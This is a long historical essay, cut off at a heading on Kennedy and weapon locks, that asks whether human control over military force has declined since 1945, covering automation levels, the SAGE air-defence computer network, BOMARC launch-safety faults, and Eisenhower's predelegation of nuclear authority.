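# Has direct human control over the use of military force declined? Nuclear crises, early warning and automated air defence since 1945

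## What human control over force means, and how to tell whether it has declined

Human control over military force means that a person decides whether a weapon fires, what it fires at, and when it stops. Since 1945 armed forces have handed parts of this work to radars, satellites, computers and self-firing weapons, mainly because aircraft and missiles began to arrive too fast for people to respond. Governments have also, at times, let officers far below the head of state use powerful weapons on their own judgement. These developments suggest a loss of control, but it is harder to say whether the loss has been steady or whether people have sometimes taken control back, because "control" covers several things, and one can increase while another decreases.

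Air defence shows the change most plainly. An anti-aircraft gunner of the 1940s watched and listened for aircraft, and fired if one threatened him or the place he guarded. In both wars against Iraq, crews of Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system that entered service in the early 1980s, let it engage ballistic missiles automatically while they watched a display, with seconds at best to stop a shot. The gunner could misjudge what he saw, but Patriot's operators have to judge conclusions that a machine has drawn from things they cannot see. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the whole shift as one from operating a weapon to supervising it. It also reports that Patriot misclassified some of the objects it tracked, which led to what it calls an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces.

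### What there is to control

Any use of force involves four tasks: detecting an object, identifying it, deciding whether to attack it, and firing. A machine can take over one of these while people still do the others. An early warning system (the satellites, radars and computers that report a missile or bomber attack) detects and to some extent identifies, but does not fire. Identification often determines the decision to attack, because a crew that believes the mark on its screen is an incoming missile has little left to decide. Arguments about automation nevertheless tend to focus on the decision itself.

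In American nuclear forces, the same tasks are spread across a continent and into space. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe sensors that detect a launch, systems that combine the reports into one picture, and communications that carry orders outward, with the decision reserved to the president. They cite an estimate that the chain has more than 200 separate parts. The president therefore relies on a picture that machines have largely assembled.

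Starting a use of force also differs from escalating one. A ship's gun that shoots down a missile during a battle adds little to a war already under way. A missile fired at an airliner in peacetime could start a conflict, and a single nuclear weapon could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. A captain may have full authority to defend the ship without having any authority to widen the war, so the automation of close-in defence by navies is weak evidence of who can start a nuclear exchange.

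### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary treats the use of force as a loop of sensing, judging, acting and sensing again. A human is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot fire until a person approves, and *on the loop* if the weapon fires by itself unless a supervisor stops it in time. People are *out of the loop* if the weapon selects a target and fires without any human input. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into these categories, but counted a weapon as out of the loop if supervision was so limited that nobody could override it in practice. Even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, agreed that a supervisor who rubber-stamps engagements provides no effective oversight.

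The US Department of Defense classifies weapons differently. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon with a human on the loop is therefore autonomous under this definition, however closely that person supervises it. As Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive does not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials often cite such a requirement.

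These definitions are changing. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that there is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. A comparison across eighty years needs a measure that stays the same when official definitions change.

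### Five levels of automation

Phrases such as "in the loop" are appealingly simple, as *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) concedes, but each covers a wide range of human control. "In the loop" describes both a gunner with binoculars and an officer who presses a button to accept a computer's choice. A five-level scale places the two at different levels.

| Level | Who does what | Position of the human |
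|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person does everything | In the loop |
| 2 | A machine detects and reports; a person decides and fires | In the loop |
| 3 | A machine proposes an action; a person approves it | In the loop |
| 4 | A machine fires unless a person stops it | On the loop |
| 5 | A machine fires and nobody can stop it | Out of the loop |

The five-level scale simplifies the levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described for remotely controlled underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Sheridan's later version, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, has ten steps. At the first step, the computer offers no help. Over the next four, it offers a full set of actions, narrows them to a few, suggests one, and carries that one out if the operator approves. At the sixth, the operator has a limited time to veto the action. The last four differ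 mostly in whether the computer tells the operator what it has done, and at the tenth it ignores the operator altogether. The five-level scale omits that detail but adds a separate level for machines that only report, which Sheridan's list of actions lacks and a history of nuclear warning needs.

A level describes how a weapon is being used, so the same weapon can operate at several levels. When a Patriot operator switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode, the system moves immediately from level 3 to level 4. Sheridan calls this trading control, as distinct from sharing it. The hard part of trading control is deciding when to take it back.

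The levels also overstate human control, because approval at level 3 and a veto at level 4 protect anyone only if the person is paying attention and is ready to disagree. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers have tried to keep operators alert by making them fill in a log, but operators have learned to do so without thinking. People who rely on a machine's output also tend to accept it without adequate checking and become less attentive to evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described a growing class of jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do. Such findings lie behind the demand for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard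 that requires understanding and judgement as well as the means to approve or veto an action.

### Rank, and why an officer is not a machine

The second measure is the rank of the most junior person whose decision is enough to fire the weapon. At level 5 nobody decides at the moment of firing, so the relevant person is whoever switched the system on.

Armies had reasons to push authority downward long before computers. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, trace the German practice of *Auftragstaktik*, or mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and junior leaders decide how to achieve it. Battles had become too large and too fast for detailed orders from the rear. Simonetti and Tripodi worry that, now that networks let a distant headquarters watch a small unit in real time, commanders who once guided their subordinates can start dictating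 their actions. If they are right, better machines can pull authority back up the chain of command, and the rank measure can recover even as automation increases.

Delegating a decision to either a lieutenant or a machine takes it away from the head of government, but delegating it to a machine also removes a person who could doubt an order, notice a fact that its author never foresaw, or refuse. Human Rights Watch adds that a soldier can feel compassion and can be punished, whereas blame for the actions of a fully autonomous weapon is hard to assign to the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer. People in a chain of command may also add checks that nobody designed. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, recounts reports that in President Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the military not to act on White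 House orders, especially nuclear ones, unless he or Henry Kissinger had cleared them. Schlesinger later gave a milder account, saying he only wanted to protect the proper chain of command.

A lieutenant's freedom to use his own judgement also makes him dangerous, because he may panic, misread his instructions or act on a private view of the national interest. A machine does none of these things, but it applies criteria that people wrote months or years earlier, even to situations they never imagined. Delegating to an officer changes who makes the judgement, while delegating to a machine means the judgement is made earlier, before anyone knows the facts of the case. Counting both simply as "less control" would obscure this difference and the different remedies each requires. A lock or a recalled permission can restrain an officer, but restraining an automatic system requires a change of mode,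 design or law.

### How long there is to decide

The third measure is the time between the first moment anyone could know of an attack and the last moment a decision could still matter. The figures below give the upper limit, which is the time until the weapon arrives. They are rounded and assume typical ranges and speeds, and individual weapons vary considerably.

| Attack | Assumed path | Time to arrival |
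|---|---|---|
| Bomber | 3,000 km from an Arctic radar to a city, at 800 km/h | Nearly 4 hours |
| Intercontinental missile | About 10,000 km | About 30 minutes |
| Submarine-launched missile | 2,000–3,000 km | About 10–15 minutes |
| Low-flying anti-ship missile | About 25 km from the radar horizon, at 300 m/s | About 80 seconds |

The last row follows from the curve of the Earth, which hides a low missile from a ship's radar until it is close. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the radar horizon is roughly

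$$d \approx 4.1\left(\sqrt{h_{\text{radar}}}+\sqrt{h_{\text{missile}}}\right).$$

A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 3 metres from no more than about 25 km away (4.1 × (√20 + √3)). A missile just below the speed of sound, travelling at 300 metres a second, covers that distance in about 83 seconds. In that time the crew must confirm that the track is real, identify it, choose a response and leave the defending weapon time to reach its target. Against a supersonic missile travelling at 800 metres a second, they have about 31 seconds. Department of Defense policy takes account of these short warning times. Operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other materiel do not need the senior review required for other autonomous weapons.

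The time available for a nuclear decision depends partly on policy. A president has under half an hour only if the plan is launch under attack, which means firing missiles after an attack is detected and before its warheads land. A country whose forces and leaders can survive a first strike can wait. Davis, a former Pentagon official, argues that a response to a surprise nuclear attack could reasonably wait many hours, and that the United States should keep launch under attack only as an option for extreme alerts. He also contends that launch under attack was the operational default during the Cold War, whatever policymakers intended. A ship's captain under attack cannot wait without the ship being hit.

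Automation at level 2 can also give people more time to decide. Satellites that detect a rocket's heat soon after launch give about twice as much warning of an intercontinental attack as ground radars alone.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma. They call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

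The goals of "always" and "never" conflict. Davis describes two ways for a state to make sure it can retaliate after an attack. It can keep its leaders alive long enough to give the order, or it can give subordinates permission in advance, which strategists call predelegation. Leaders can try to give the order in time by launching under attack, or they can ride the attack out. Predelegation and launch under attack both make retaliation more certain, but predelegation puts more people in a position to launch by mistake, and launch under attack could be triggered by a false alarm. Coded locks and requirements for a second person's consent make a mistaken or unauthorised launch less likely, but each adds something that could fail during a real attack. A government that favours "always" will tend to lose control on the measures of rank and time, while one that favours "never" will tend to regain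 it. The extreme form of "always" is a machine that retaliates by itself, at level 5. Hawley and colleagues expect more and more of an air battle to run automatically, but they use a computer that launches nuclear missiles without human consent as their example of something totally unacceptable.

### What would count as a steady decline

Write *L* for the level of automation, *R* for the rank of the most junior person who can authorise fire, and *T* for the time available. A monotonic decline in control, meaning one with no reversals, requires that for any earlier date 1 and later date 2

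$$L_2 \ge L_1,\qquad R_2 \le R_1,\qquad T_2 \le T_1,$$

with a real change in at least one of them over the whole period. Machines never give a task back, authority never moves up the chain, and decisions never gain time. The comparison has to stay within one function, nuclear release with nuclear release or ship defence with ship defence. Otherwise the arrival of a new kind of weapon could pass for a change in the old one.

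That claim is demanding, because a single well-documented reversal refutes it. For example, a government might withdraw nuclear authority from its field commanders, or fit a lock that only a higher headquarters can open. A legislature might forbid automatic firing, or an armed force might again require a person's approval in a system that had fired without it. The reversal has to last and change practice, so turning off automatic mode for an afternoon does not count, nor does a regulation that operators ignore.

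Control can recover several times and still end up lower than it began, so evidence that it sometimes recovered would not refute the claim that it declined overall. The measures may also disagree. For example, strikes that a major once chose unaided might now be proposed by a computer and approved by a minister. Control over force as a whole could shrink even if every type of weapon kept its level of automation for decades, because armed forces might buy more of the automatic types and fewer of the others. Only a count across many weapons would reveal this kind of decline.

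## Computers in American air defence: SAGE, from 1958 to the 1980s

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was a network of computers that the US Air Force built to track aircraft approaching North America and direct fighters and missiles against them. Its first centre opened in 1958, and the last of its original computers ran until 1983. SAGE put computers between the radars and the officers who decided whether to shoot, on a larger scale than anyone had attempted before. It is therefore early evidence of how much control people lose when a machine prepares the information they act on.

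### Why telephones and plotting boards were too slow

In 1950, radar detected aircraft, but people did the rest of the work. An operator read an aircraft's position from a screen and telephoned it to a control centre, where plotters marked it on a board and a controller decided where to send the fighters. *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, by the SAGE developers Everett, Zraket and Bennington, described these methods as almost identical to those of the Second World War. Bombers had become much faster since the war. At 800 km/h a bomber covers about 13 km a minute, so a report that takes three minutes to reach the board shows the aircraft 40 km behind its true position.

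The Soviet Union's first atomic test, in 1949, made American air defence urgent. *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards 1998), a public lecture by a SAGE engineer, a SAGE programmer and a historian, describes how the Air Force at first recruited civilians to watch the sky with binoculars and telephone the nearest air base. At its peak the scheme had 305,000 volunteers at 8,000 posts, and they mistook birds and airliners for Soviet bombers. Commanders ignored the reports because real bombers would have arrived before anyone could check a sighting. Air defence also had to stop a much larger share of attackers than in earlier wars. British defenders shot down about 10% of attacking aircraft in the Battle of Britain and won, but if even half a dozen bombers with nuclear weapons got through, the result would be a catastrophe.

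The remedy came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Jay Forrester was building a digital computer called Whirlwind. He had meant it to run a flight simulator, so it had to respond as quickly as a pilot moved the controls. Most computers of the time worked through long scientific calculations instead. George Valley, an MIT professor whom the Air Force had asked to study air defence, saw that Whirlwind's speed would also suit radar. From 1953 a trial network in New England fed it radar data, which was simulated at first and later came from real bombers playing the enemy. *Command and Control Planning*, McMullen's official history of the Air Defense Command, dates the decision to automate to 1952–53 and calls automation at that time "an infant science".

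Many in the Air Force did not want SAGE. The service's strategy was to bomb Soviet aircraft before they left the ground, which left little for a defence at home to do. Rozee (2015) adds in *The Air Force Goes Digital* that many in the service distrusted an automated, digital system, and that a less advanced rival, ADIS, fitted their traditions better. Competition with the Army helped to overcome this resistance. Les Earnest, the engineer in the 1998 lecture, wrote in *SAGE-BOMARC risks* (1989) that SAGE was also meant to counter the political threat from Nike, the Army's anti-aircraft missile system. The shortage of time was real, but it did not require a computer, which scientists promoted when many officers would have preferred better tools for the existing crews.

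### One bomber's path through the system

In 1959, radar would have detected a bomber approaching the New England coast. Equipment at the radar site would have turned the echo into digits and sent them by telephone line to a direction centre at 1,300 pulses a second, without anyone reading out a position. The direction centre was a four-storey concrete building that controlled the air defence of one sector. Its computer, the AN/FSQ-7, combined the reports from every radar into a single map, joined successive echoes into a track, and calculated the aircraft's speed. Tracking operators monitored the result.

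Identification remained a human task. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes how an operator could point a light gun at a track on the screen to give it an identification number. The computer held the flight plans of friendly aircraft, which helped the crew to recognise an airliner. If the tracking operators could not account for an aircraft, they passed it to an identification section, whose staff decided whether it was hostile.

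An alarm then sounded in the weapons section. A senior director assessed the threat and gave the track to a weapons director, who decided whether to send interceptors and handed the engagement to an intercept director. The computer predicted where the fighters could meet the bomber and calculated the headings that would take them there. At first the intercept director read these headings to the pilot by radio. Later the computer sent them over a data link to a display in the cockpit, and in some aircraft to the autopilot. According to an article republished by Pocket, the pilot of such an aircraft adjusted only the throttle until his own radar picked up the target. He then took control, selected a weapon and fired, after which the autopilot flew him home.

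Earnest recalled that the first version of the guidance program ignored the fighter's turning radius, so it could call for turns that no aircraft could make.

SAGE could also send a BOMARC, a long-range anti-aircraft missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. A rocket lifted the missile vertically, and a ramjet then carried it at high altitude while the computer on the ground steered it. Near the target, a signal from the computer switched on the missile's downward-looking radar, and the missile was supposed to find the bomber and dive on it. A fighter pilot could look at the aircraft ahead of him and hold his fire, but with BOMARC the last person to judge the target was an officer at a console, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away.

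### Dates, size and cost

The direction centre at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey began work in June 1958. Others opened about every two months until 1961, although the Computer History Museum dates full operation to 1963. The developers expected about thirty direction centres. James Wong, the programmer in the lecture, counted twenty, plus four higher-level combat centres and one centre in Canada that did both jobs. The historian Paul Edwards counted 23 sectors.

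More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each direction centre. They depended on two identical computers, one of them on standby, with nearly 60,000 vacuum tubes each. Edwards put the cost of the whole system at between $4 billion and $12 billion in roughly 1960 dollars. The range is wide because it is hard to separate SAGE from the radars and weapons around it.

### What it could have done in a war

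The computers themselves were reliable. A SAGE computer was out of service for between one and ten hours a year, while others of the period lost weeks or months. The Air Force went much further in its publicity film, promising "the finest possible air defense against attack by manned bombers", but two of the three speakers in 1998 did not believe this.

Earnest had worked on SAGE's weapons at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In his first week there he asked a radar specialist what happened if the enemy jammed the radars, and the man replied, "Well, we shut down." SAGE could not track bombers that jammed its radars and dropped chaff, the metal strips that clutter a radar screen. Earnest dismissed later attempts to fix this as makeshift. The specifications did not require the system to stop any particular kind of bomber raid. The Air Force had also put many of SAGE's centres on its own nuclear bomber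 bases, which a Soviet attack would have struck first, and had rejected MIT's advice to bury the centres.

Edwards said that many of the tests "were fudged to make it appear that it would work", though he did not name a particular exercise. Neither he nor Earnest estimated how many bombers SAGE would have stopped, so their testimony does not show how badly it would have done. It does explain how SAGE could look good in a trial and still fail in a war. A test against bombers that do not jam the radars measures tracking and guidance, which Earnest agreed the hardware did well enough in peacetime, but a real attacker would have started by jamming the radars.

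The software raised a different kind of doubt. A physicist can calculate whether a radar is powerful enough or an interceptor fast enough, but no comparable calculation shows that a very large program will behave correctly in a battle that has never happened. Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments that Count* (2013), a history of American missile defence from 1949 to 2012 with computing at its centre, examines how physicists and computer scientists approached the subject, according to a review by Cimbala (2014).

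Edwards put SAGE's first operational program, in 1958, at about a quarter of a million lines, and called it the most complex system anyone had built. Wong recalled that the requirements were so vague that three programmers would read them in three ways. At McGuire the Air Force tried out new hardware, software and procedures all at once, and Wong's employer sent 70 programmers to make them work together. When something failed, the programmers and engineers blamed each other's work. Wong's teams had almost no tools for finding errors beyond running the program to see whether it stopped, and sometimes photographing the console lights when it did. They got the system running, and by the later sites 15 programmers were enough. But the faults they corrected had appeared in peacetime, and an attack with jamming and dozens of bombers could have exposed others.

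### How real was the human check?

SAGE was "semi-automatic" in that it needed people to fire its weapons. Everett and colleagues held that operators were needed above all for tactical judgements, such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. When a member of the 1998 audience asked whether SAGE could launch without human intervention, Earnest said it could not. A weapons director had to designate the target, and an intercept director then had to launch the missile or fighter. Edwards added that the designers had contemplated automatic launch.

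Some sources describe a larger role for the computer. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists assigning targets to weapons among the manual tasks that SAGE took over. *SAGE System*, a guide to the software, describes a program that "controls the complex decision making process" of air defence. These accounts are compatible with Earnest's if the computer worked out an assignment and an officer approved it. The program included a weapons assignment function, and the screens showed predicted points of interception, but nothing left the ground until the directors acted. This corresponds to level 3 on the five-level scale.

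The value of that approval depended on what the officer could know. The computer filtered what each operator saw and could force an urgent display onto his screen. It could also reject an instruction he typed, and a small second screen then showed him the reason. He had no independent view of the sky, but neither did the controller at the old plotting board, who relied on a chain of hurried telephone calls. The SAGE officer had more time than a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile. A bomber far out at sea left him minutes to ask for more information or send a fighter for a closer look, so his approval was a real check, at least for piloted interceptors.

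BOMARC's wiring was a weaker point, because a rule that two people must act is useless if a missile can receive a command that nobody sent. Earnest led the team that had to prove BOMARC safe enough to carry a nuclear warhead. The team had to show that an accidental launch was extremely improbable and that no single person could cause one. In the lecture he described two faults that engineers found in the system:

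- Crews tested the missiles by switching the launch site to a test setting and sending simulated firing commands. If they then switched back to the operating setting without resetting each missile, all the missiles would rise and fire. Boeing, the manufacturer, quickly corrected this.
- Two telephone lines linked the computer to each launch site, and a device switched to the second if the first failed. If both failed, it amplified the noise on the line into a stream of random digits. Earnest's team calculated that such a stream would produce a valid firing command in a little over two minutes.

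That second figure is less surprising than it sounds. In a random stream of *r* binary digits a second, a given command *n* digits long turns up on average about once every

$$\frac{2^{n}}{r}\ \text{seconds}.$$

At 1,300 digits a second, the speed of SAGE's radar lines, noise would produce a 17-digit command about every 100 seconds. To take off, the missile also needed to receive a direction, a speed and an altitude within a limited time, and noise was very unlikely to supply them all. The missile would probably rise into its firing position and then shut down instead. According to Earnest, a missile near Washington did this two weeks after he issued his report. Engineers then changed the device so that it shut down when both lines failed.

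### What SAGE left behind

Edwards counted about 25 other computerised command systems that the armed forces began building in the late 1950s and the 1960s, including one for the nuclear bomber force. Earnest thought most of them did not work, but Edwards was more interested in why the armed forces kept ordering them. SAGE had turned the Air Force from a sceptic into the leading military advocate of computers and encouraged a lasting belief that nuclear war had a technical solution.

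In "We Defend Every Place", the opening chapter of *The Closed World* (1996), Edwards describes how the idea was applied in the Vietnam War. From 1967 to 1972 an American centre in Thailand collected signals from sensors scattered along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Its computers worked out where trucks were heading, guided jets there and could release the bombs, while the pilot might only watch. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed over 35,000 trucks, but a Senate subcommittee reported in 1971 that the previous year's claims far exceeded the US embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. The other side had learned to fool the sensors with tape-recorded engine noise and bags of urine.

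In the same war, authority moved up the chain of command. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's office chose exact bombing targets in North Vietnam and decided what weather missions could fly in, and President Johnson sometimes took part. Edwards quotes the military historian Martin van Creveld, who attributes this centralisation partly to computers and communications, and partly to fear of starting a nuclear war by accident. Automation could therefore increase while more senior people chose the targets.

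SAGE was losing its purpose before the Air Force had finished it, because intercontinental missiles had become the main threat and SAGE could do nothing against them. The centre at Minot, North Dakota, opened in June 1961 and closed in May 1963. The Air Force installed one transistorised successor to the AN/FSQ-7, then gave up the plan because of the expense. It used the remaining vacuum-tube machines to watch for bombers until 1983, when a network with newer computers had taken over. That network also formed tracks automatically and left officers to commit fighters, so people did not go back to plotting tracks when SAGE ended. The retirement of BOMARC in 1972 came closer to restoring human control, since it removed a weapon that made its final attack without a pilot. However, the Air Force was discarding an ageing missile and did not take back any task from the computers that directed its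 fighters.

| Measure | Before SAGE | With SAGE | After 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Who could fire | A pilot sent by a controller | A pilot sent by a weapons director; for BOMARC, two directors at consoles | A pilot sent by an officer at a console |
| Time to decide about a bomber | The bomber's flight time, less minutes spent on reporting | The same flight time, with much less spent on reporting | As with SAGE |

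Greater automation was the only change that clearly reduced human control. Officers had more usable time than before because the computer took over the reporting, so the main limit on their time was the bomber's speed. Officers of about the same rank as before, far below the president, still decided whether to fire. They could use a nuclear warhead without asking him only under permission he had given in advance.

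## Advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and the locks that limited it

President Dwight Eisenhower gave American air defence officers permission to use nuclear warheads in April 1956. By the end of 1959 he had also given a few of the most senior commanders permission to use other nuclear weapons, under stricter conditions, if an attack left them no time or no way to reach him. Later governments narrowed the senior commanders' permission and put locks on many weapons, and by 1986 the armed forces had retired the nuclear air defence warheads. These changes affected which people could decide to use nuclear weapons, but did not give the decision to machines.

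### From the generals to the president

Truman gave no direct order for the first atomic bombing. Knight-Boyle (2025) argues in *All the King's Weapons* that Truman inherited a plan to bomb Japan and let it proceed. General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project, drafted the order, and the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it. General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the bombers, could choose the day and pick the target from a list of four cities, and was to drop further bombs as soon as he had them.

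On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Authority to use nuclear weapons therefore moved up to the President before any of it was delegated down the chain of command.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred nuclear weapons from the Army to a commission of five civilians. Only the president could direct the commission to hand any over to the military. Custody mattered because the bombs had no locks, so anyone who held a complete one could set it off. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal pressed for military custody. Truman refused, saying that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. That September the National Security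 Council adopted a paper, NSC-30, that reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president.

Knight-Boyle points out that this arrangement, now known as sole authority, began as a way to prevent nuclear use. Its defenders today value it mainly because one person can act quickly.

### Nuclear weapons against bombers

Civilian custody suited weapons that nobody expected to need within minutes, but fighters waiting to intercept bombers needed their weapons at their own bases. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of MIT, advised Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament of air defence. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) explain the reasoning. Fast, high-flying bombers were hard to hit, but a nuclear blast would destroy a bomber and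 the bombs on board even if the weapon narrowly missed. The panel calculated that all the defensive warheads together would have about the explosive power of one strategic weapon, and it expected little harm to people on the ground.

The armed forces soon had several such weapons besides BOMARC, the long-range missile that SAGE guided:

- Genie was a rocket that a fighter fired at bombers. The Air Force declared it operational on 1 January 1957. That July, an interceptor detonated one 18,000 feet above a photographer and five Air Force officers, and the officers had volunteered to stand there.
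- Nike Hercules was an Army missile launched from the ground. It could carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead.
- Falcon was a missile about two metres long, carried by the F-102 fighter. Its nuclear version had a warhead of only 50 pounds, less than a quarter of the weight of Genie's.

War plans called for using thousands of these weapons. The historian Christopher Bright, whose research the National Security Archive presents, found that they made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961. In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted air defence around Florida to use only conventional weapons. The air defence commander reminded them that most Nike Hercules units had no conventional warheads. Army staff found that 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. At sites with none, an officer permitted to use nuclear weapons had little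 discretion, because he had nothing else to fire.

Eisenhower approved the rules for these weapons on 18 April 1956. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a White House analysis from 1958, says the rules covered the United States, its territories and the air defence zones off its coasts. The procedures that put the rules into effect were dated 7 December 1956, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*.

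The permission was supposed to be secret, but General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defence, described it to a magazine in September 1957. He said the president had approved the use of any available weapon "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". He added that his staff would probably be on the telephone to Washington "when the thing went off". On this account, the crucial judgement was whether an aircraft was hostile. In a SAGE sector, the staff of the identification section made that judgement.

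The pressure for advance permission came from the short range of each defending weapon and from the wish to stop bombers far from their targets. Bombers from the Arctic would have taken hours to arrive, but a crew whose missiles had a range of 130 km would have had only about ten minutes to identify a bomber flying at 800 km/h, obtain permission and fire, even if distant radars had been following it for hours. A president could have given permission while the bombers were on their way, but the Killian panel did not want the defence to depend on reaching him.

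According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower also considered advance authority to attack military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter" than other nuclear use. A warhead that explodes over one's own country or an ally's destroys attackers who have already come, while one that explodes on Soviet soil invites retaliation. This distinction is sound, but it assumes that the target really is a bomber and that the Soviet Union would regard a nuclear explosion near its aircraft as defensive. Bright suggests that the air defence weapons may have been among the most dangerous in the arsenal, because they were so widespread and officers could use them without asking.

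Eisenhower was far more cautious with the same weapons in peacetime. In July 1958 he halted a live nuclear test of Genie and Nike Hercules over the Gulf of Mexico after Secretary of State John Foster Dulles consulted Cuba and Mexico and advised moving it to the Pacific.

### The instructions to senior commanders

Permission to retaliate against the Soviet Union itself took much longer to prepare. Eisenhower approved general guidelines in May 1957, and officials spent over two years turning them into instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how the president kept tightening the drafts. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving such authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He expected only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would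 have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. That December he insisted that commanders get his specific approval before passing the authority down, for example to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Germany.

The recipients included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could use nuclear weapons only when "the urgency of time and circumstances" clearly ruled out a decision by the president or his lawful successor, and the permission lapsed as soon as they could reach either. The attack also had to threaten the United States or a major American force. A commander could retaliate for an attack on the continental United States only if he knew that it was nuclear and had really happened.

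In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules for President Lyndon Johnson. Together with the air defence permission, they amounted to three degrees of freedom:

| Attack | Duty to consult the president | What a commander could strike |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approaching the United States, or submarines about to fire missiles at it | None | The bombers or submarines |
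| Major attack on American forces abroad | Every effort that did not endanger his command | The attacking forces, but not Soviet territory |
| Strategic attack on the United States | Every effort that did not endanger his command | Soviet territory |

The "retaliation" in the second row carried the risk that the United States would use nuclear weapons first, because the attack on American forces did not have to be nuclear. For example, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons if Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany and he could not reach Washington. Burr notes that Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it, because NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early in any large war in Europe and he did not believe that Soviet leaders would choose to destroy themselves.

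The instructions also worked only if generals read them as the president did. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. No rule Eisenhower approved gave LeMay that choice. Eisenhower seems to have seen the danger. In November 1959 he told the Pentagon to brief the commanders until they were "of one mind" about the letter and spirit of his instructions.

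### What predelegation gains and what it risks

The political scientist Peter Feaver describes nuclear command as a trilemma. He adds a third demand to "always" and "never", which is that civilians must control nuclear weapons more tightly than they control any other weapon. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers examine how predelegation affects all three.

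The great advantage of advance authority is that an enemy cannot disable the arsenal by killing the president or cutting his communications. Feaver and Geers consider the alternatives worse. The law passes the presidency to the vice president, then the speaker of the House, and so on down a list of people who may know little about the war plans and may die in the same attack. If command passed down the military hierarchy instead, several people could each believe they were in charge as their communications failed and recovered. Written permission costs little, keeps the legal authority with the president and lets him make the conditions as strict as he likes.

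A commander with advance authority to use nuclear weapons must already have everything he needs to issue a valid launch order, so a lock that only the president could open would defeat the purpose. The commander can therefore also issue an unauthorised order, and his subordinates will have no way to tell the difference. Predelegation favours "always" (weapons can be used when authorised) over "never" (they are not used without authorisation), and it weakens civilian control.

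Feaver and Geers regard the risk as tolerable only if commanders are completely honest, but honest commanders can also make mistakes. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide whether to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

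A president can make the same mistake, and may be under greater pressure. Blair (2018), a former missile launch officer, compares him to the conductor of a runaway train and says the launch procedure could rush him into "retaliating" against a false alarm. Feaver and Geers quote a 1978 Pentagon advisory study, which said that a president in Washington could command the forces until the attack killed him or try to escape, but could not do both. A president who knows that a general elsewhere can retaliate after his death has one less reason to fire before he is sure. On this argument, delegating authority gives the president more time to decide.

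The argument is persuasive about the survival of command, but it does not apply to missiles in known silos, which an attack could destroy no matter who had the authority to fire them. A president who feared losing those missiles would still have a reason to hurry.

Presidents also barred commanders overseas from striking Soviet territory on their own authority, to try to keep a battle over Berlin from automatically becoming a world war. The National Security Archive points out that the first unified war plan, of 1960, fitted badly with this aim because it called for massive nuclear use in the opening attack. Soviet leaders had also publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

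### Kennedy and the locks

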